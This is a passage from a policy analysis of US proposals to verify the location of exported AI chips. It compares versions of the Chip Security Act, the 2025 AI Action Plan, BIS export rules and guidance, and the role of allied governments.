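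The narrowing can be read in two ways, both partly right. The first is that a narrower tool is easier for other countries to accept. A government can test a mechanism that only signs replies to a landmark server much more easily than one that also analyses workloads, and has less reason to fear what the mechanism might reveal. It can also plan on the mechanism's function staying roughly the same. The May 2025 bills gave no such assurance, because the Secretary could have expanded the mandate for any foreign policy reason.

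A mandate limited to location is also harder to use against the countries that accept it. Washington could learn from workload reports, but not from location checks, when a foreign company had started training its next model or when a defence ministry was suddenly using much more computing power.

On the second reading, the drafters gave up workload verification, which a future agreement would need. If governments agreed in 2030 to limit training, they would have to develop and test workload verification then, perhaps under great time pressure, and decide what to do about millions of chips designed without it.

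The two readings conflict less if one separates studying a method from requiring it. The May 2025 bills required the Secretary to study workload verification and allowed the Secretary to impose it afterward. The threat to other countries came from the power to impose it. The study would have produced estimates of cost, reliability and resistance to cheating, and other governments could have used some of these if the Secretary had published them. It would have been better to keep the study and remove the Secretary's power to impose workload verification unilaterally.

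The loss is still fairly limited. A rival would hardly have trusted workload reports from a mechanism that the Secretary of Commerce and the Pentagon had chosen, so an agreement would have needed a different design anyway. The June amendment also supports some relevant research, including updated threat models and ways to share information about chips while protecting companies' intellectual property.

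Funding may restrict the research more than the bill's wording does. CBO estimates that all of BIS's work under the March text would cost $2 million a year from 2027 to 2030 and $3 million in 2031. Testing whether a hostile state could falsify a training record would probably need a separate budget.

### Who would have to agree to an expansion?

Every version of the bill lets the Secretary of Commerce expand the mandate without anyone else's agreement. The Senate bill required the Secretary to coordinate with the Secretary of Defense on the assessment and the report. That might have slowed a decision, but the Secretary of Commerce would still have decided which mechanisms to require. Under the June amendment, the Secretary must consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, other relevant departments and the public during the assessment, but none of them can block the decision.

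Congress would receive the reports and could pass a new law if it disagreed, but the Act gives it no special vote on an expansion. None of the versions requires the Secretary to warn the governments of countries where the chips are located or get their consent.

The June amendment therefore reduces what the Secretary could do but gives no one else a share in the decision. Suppose Malaysia encouraged its data centres to accept location checks in 2028, and in 2030 the Secretary proposed to require monthly usage reports from new chips. Malaysia could accept the requirement or tell its companies to stop buying the chips. Its trade ministry could presumably also comment during the public consultation, but with no more formal say than a chip company or a private citizen.

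## What did the White House and the Commerce Department commit themselves to?

The White House committed only to exploring location verification, and Commerce did not mention it in its main 2025 guidance to exporters. Both could have done much more without waiting for Congress. Commerce has since written several important rules for AI chips, but they mainly concern who buys and uses the chips.

### One sentence in the AI Action Plan

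The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* covers location verification in one sentence. It assigns the work to the Commerce Department, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, and the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy. Together with industry, they are to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" on advanced AI chips. The aim is to make sure that none of the chips are in "countries of concern".

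The recommendation to "explore" sets no deadline and doesn't call for a report or any particular result. Officials could meet Nvidia, study the options, reject them all and still have followed it. Some news coverage made the recommendation sound firmer. TimesLIVE's *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025) describes a recommendation to implement export controls that would verify chips' locations, and reports that lawmakers from both parties applauded it.

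OSTP director Michael Kratsios expected officials to carry out the plan's policies within six to twelve months, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. That meant by late July 2026, since the plan was published on 23 July 2025. But outsiders can't easily tell whether officials have finished exploring something.

The word "existing" implies that some chips already have features that officials could use. This is plausible, since an H100 can already sign a challenge. The checks could therefore also extend to chips already abroad, most of which the bills leave out. "New" could cover both firmware and hardware changes.

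The plan is more technical than the June 2026 amendment because it refers to features "on" a chip, which points to something like a ping rather than an inspector's visit. A company might comply with the amendment through audits or written statements. Unlike the plan, however, the amendment would create a legal duty.

Checking that chips are "not in countries of concern" means answering the narrower of the two location questions, which the June 2026 amendment later adopted. The plan doesn't list the countries. Taken literally, its aim conflicts with the administration's decision, within five months, to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. Officials would have to distinguish chips that were in China with permission from those there without it.

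The recommendation is one sentence long and, as is normal at that length, contains no privacy rule and doesn't cover who would hold the keys, run the landmark servers or keep the results. It names industry as a partner in the work but doesn't mention the governments of the countries where the chips would be.

### What does the plan ask of allies?

The plan next recommends that Commerce work with intelligence officials on enforcing chip controls worldwide. They would look for places where smugglers were diverting chips, and could then increase end-use monitoring there, which means checking, often in person, that buyers are using the goods as promised. The plan emphasizes countries where BIS has no Export Control Officer, an official posted abroad whose work includes such checks.

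Remote location checks would be most useful in those countries. A host government might still worry about who would see the results, because neither recommendation restricts officials from sharing them with intelligence agencies.

A separate part of the plan, on aligning protection measures, calls for allies to "follow U.S. controls, and not backfill", meaning that their companies should not sell what American companies are no longer allowed to sell. To increase alignment, the United States could use foreign direct product rules and secondary tariffs, which penalise a country for its dealings with another. Commerce and the Pentagon are to ensure that allies adopt American export controls.

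The plan also calls for allies to help develop new controls and for US agencies to share information about "complementary technology protection measures". Japan could therefore have some influence over a future American rule, or write a matching one. But the plan does not give allies a role in checking chip locations, such as joint inspections, a second landmark server or access to results. Even if Japan adopted every American control, it might not learn what BIS knew about the chips in Osaka.

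The plan also offers little support for a neutral verifier. It favours "plurilateral" controls, which a limited group of willing countries agree among themselves, over relying solely on multilateral treaty bodies, though the word "solely" leaves a small opening for such a body. It also calls for American diplomats to counter authoritarian influence in standard-setting organisations, which would make it awkward to work with China on a technical standard for location checks.

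The plan's programme for exporting American AI leaves more room for negotiation. Groups of companies would propose packages of chips, models and software, and federal agencies would help arrange deals that met "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". The plan doesn't list these requirements, but Crowell & Moring's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025) suggests that they would probably resemble those highlighted during President Trump's trip to the Middle East that May. This is a law firm's inference, and it doesn't establish that any Gulf agreement includes location checks. "U.S.-approved" gives Washington the final decision, but a buyer's government could at least bargain over the terms before a deal was signed.

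### What officials said in 2025

The clearest public statement from the White House came on 5 August 2025, when Kratsios told Bloomberg Television that there was discussion about "the types of software or physical changes you could make to the chips themselves" to track their location better. Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) treats this as confirmation that Washington was exploring the idea. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that Kratsios also said he had not "personally" had conversations with Nvidia.

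Kratsios spoke on the record and led one of the three bodies responsible for the work, so his remarks are better evidence of White House thinking than anonymous accounts would be. But he was describing a discussion that had not yet led to a decision. He said the plan "explicitly included" the idea. That is true of location features, but the plan covers physical changes only if "new" features include new hardware.

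Kratsios also spoke of "location-tracking", while the plan refers to verification, which need not follow a chip from place to place. He was speaking in a television interview and may not have intended the distinction. It would still have mattered to the Chinese government, whose internet regulator had summoned Nvidia five days earlier over alleged back doors and tracking.

Physical changes to a chip could allow it to hold a second government's signing key, but chips take years to design, so a partner would have to ask early. The June 2026 amendment moved away from the idea.

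Commerce had taken a different approach on 13 May 2025, between the introductions of the Senate and House bills. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 red flags and seven steps for investigating a customer. One red flag is a buyer with little or no online presence. Another is a data centre that can't confirm it has enough power, cooling or space for the servers it has ordered.

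Under the guidance, exporters should ask data centres for a written attestation that the end user is allowed to operate at the site and that the site can run the equipment. On-site visits, or checks by independent certified auditors, are listed as a best practice. Sites that can run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers merit extra scrutiny. Ten megawatts is enough for roughly 7,000 H100 chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts each, including the chip's share of the server and cooling.

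None of this uses a feature of the chip. The July 2025 draft of the House bill listed on-site audits and company certifications as acceptable chip security mechanisms, and the June 2026 amendment kept both options. If the Secretary chose only those options under the final Act, the mandate would mostly turn existing BIS advice into a legal duty. The main improvement would be that periodic audits would continue after the chips arrived, whereas much of the guidance concerns customers before a sale.

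### What has Commerce issued since?

None of Commerce's main measures on AI chips since then is publicly known to require location verification for chips. BIS may have required it in licences for individual exporters, which can include conditions that aren't public. Nvidia's decision to make some customers run Fleet Intelligence was a company policy.

The most revealing case is the rule on sales to China that BIS published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. It replaced a presumption that BIS would refuse licences for the H200 and similar chips with a case-by-case review. To qualify, an exporter has to provide nine certifications. Among other things, it must:

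- describe the physical security at the customer's site;
- obtain the customer's procedures for screening its own users;
- list intended remote users located in, or controlled from, eight places that include China, Russia and Iran;
- show that the chips aren't for military or weapons use;
- have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips before they leave.

For each chip model, the rule caps the computing power an exporter can send to China at half of what it has shipped to American customers. A smuggled chip wouldn't count towards the cap, because the exporter would have recorded it as a sale to Malaysia or another intermediate country.

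The laboratory tests a representative sample of the chips to check that they are no more powerful than the licence application states, and it has no role once the chips have left. The rule doesn't require anyone to check that a licensed chip stays with its approved Chinese buyer, even though military use is one of the main risks it addresses. BIS may confirm the exporter's certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", which might include a location check, but the rule doesn't mention one.

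A laboratory that already had the chips powered on could also record their public keys, but it would have to do this for every chip rather than a sample. That record would give a Chinese buyer little confidence, because the laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and BIS can revoke its qualification at any time, for any reason.

Commerce's later measures rely even more on the customer's identity. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere abroad if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026)). The requirement therefore covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, although a location check alone wouldn't reveal its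 parent.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim rule of that November, extends this concern to customers who rent computing power. Its summary lists licences, customer checks and reports, but doesn't mention location verification. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters must obtain and keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including whether restricted companies own those customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the data centre won't provide the information, the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use.

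The rule treats the governments of high-risk countries mainly as possible targets of enforcement. Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export rules. Malaysia therefore has a reason to police its data centres, but nothing in the rule's summary would give it access to the evidence.

The rule could still change, since BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Malaysia's trade ministry, for example, could submit a comment proposing faster licences for data centres whose chips respond to both American and Malaysian servers.

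### Who decides inside the administration?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the NSC. This is an unusual way for an agency to announce its own rule. WilmerHale interprets it as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

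BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote access. The administration then went ahead without a new law. Since the NSC is also one of the three bodies that the Action Plan asked to explore location verification, it might be able to push through a location rule that BIS was reluctant to issue.

A location condition would probably be easier to defend legally than the November remote-access rule. The condition would apply to an exported chip, which BIS clearly has the power to control, while the rule also affects a computing service that a foreign company provides from its own building.

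The administration had discussed the text of the Chip Security Act with lawmakers but had not endorsed it by late November 2026. Representative Huizenga had credited officials with technical help, which shows they were willing to improve the bill but not that they wanted it to pass. On the day Commerce announced the November rule, Trump said that selling less advanced chips was "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. His preference for sales fits both the sponsors' argument that better checks would allow more exports and the industry's argument that checks would put customers off.

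### Licence conditions, agreements and the bills

The administration could introduce location checks through individual licences, an agreement with another government, or the Act if it becomes law. The table uses the June 2026 amendment for the Act.

| | The Act | Licence conditions | Agreement with a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the terms | The Secretary, within limits set by Congress | BIS | Both governments |
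| Which chips | Covered chips exported to any foreign country | Those that need a licence | Those the governments choose |
| How soon | Up to a year after enactment | With the next licence | When both governments are ready |
| How Washington could end it | A waiver after 30 days' notice to Congress, or a new law | A change of BIS policy | Withdrawal, after any notice the governments agreed on |

The main advantage of acting without Congress is speed. The January 2026 rule took effect on the day BIS published it, without prior public comment, because export-control rules are exempt from the usual procedures. BIS could also add a condition to a single licence without writing a rule.

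But licence conditions would miss some chips that the Act would cover, such as an American cloud company's chips in Johor, Malaysia. Under the November rule, recipients with American headquarters generally don't need a licence for chips in Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, although the exemption requires monthly reports. BIS could add location results to those reports, but it would have to change the terms of the exemption.

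An agreement could give a partner something that neither the Act nor a licence would guarantee. Commerce has already designed a programme that gives foreign governments a role, the Data Center Validated End User authorisation. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains that it could include assurances from the host government and an agreement to allow on-site reviews. Export Compliance Daily (2024) adds that an approved operator could move chips within a country only to another of its own approved sites.

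Location checks would have suited that programme well. Suppose a Malaysian operator had two approved sites, one in Johor and one in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km apart. A server near each site could confirm that the chips were still close to where the operator declared them, and the Malaysian government could have run one of the servers as part of its assurances. But the November 2026 rule abolished the authorisation about two years after BIS created it, and Congress did not vote on either decision.

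The Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended Entity List restrictions to certain companies connected to those on the list, was in force for only 42 days. It took effect on 29 September 2025, and BIS then suspended it for a year because the Trump administration had promised this in a trade deal with China, according to Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* (2025). The suspension was to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it (Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025)).

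BIS can also leave a rule in place and stop enforcing it. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the Biden-era rule on the global flow of AI chips, but it didn't formally rescind the rule until November 2026. If BIS did the same with a location rule, a Japanese agency that relied on the results of the checks might find that nobody was running them, even though they were still legally required.

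This flexibility is both useful and dangerous for an agreement between rivals. Washington and Beijing could agree to a small trial of location checks, for example on licensed H200s in a few declared data centres, without waiting for Congress. But China could also ask for an end to checks on chips in Southeast Asia in exchange for an unrelated concession of its own. Japan and Malaysia might learn of the change only after the two governments had agreed on it.

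The Act would make that bargain harder, because the Secretary could not drop the requirement at will. The three conditions for a waiver concern American competitiveness, national security and foreign chips, and a promise to Beijing wouldn't meet them by itself. But the Secretary could still replace pings with company statements. That would satisfy the mandate but end the only checks that another government could repeat.

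An agreement made under the Act would be harder to undo than one that rested on licence conditions alone. The June amendment lets the Secretary consult foreign governments and vary the mechanisms by region, so the final rule could refer to an agreement with Japan and require pings there for as long as the agreement lasted. The agreement could require six months' notice before either government changed the mechanism. A later Secretary could still amend the rule, but doing so without notice would mean breaking or ending a written commitment to Japan.
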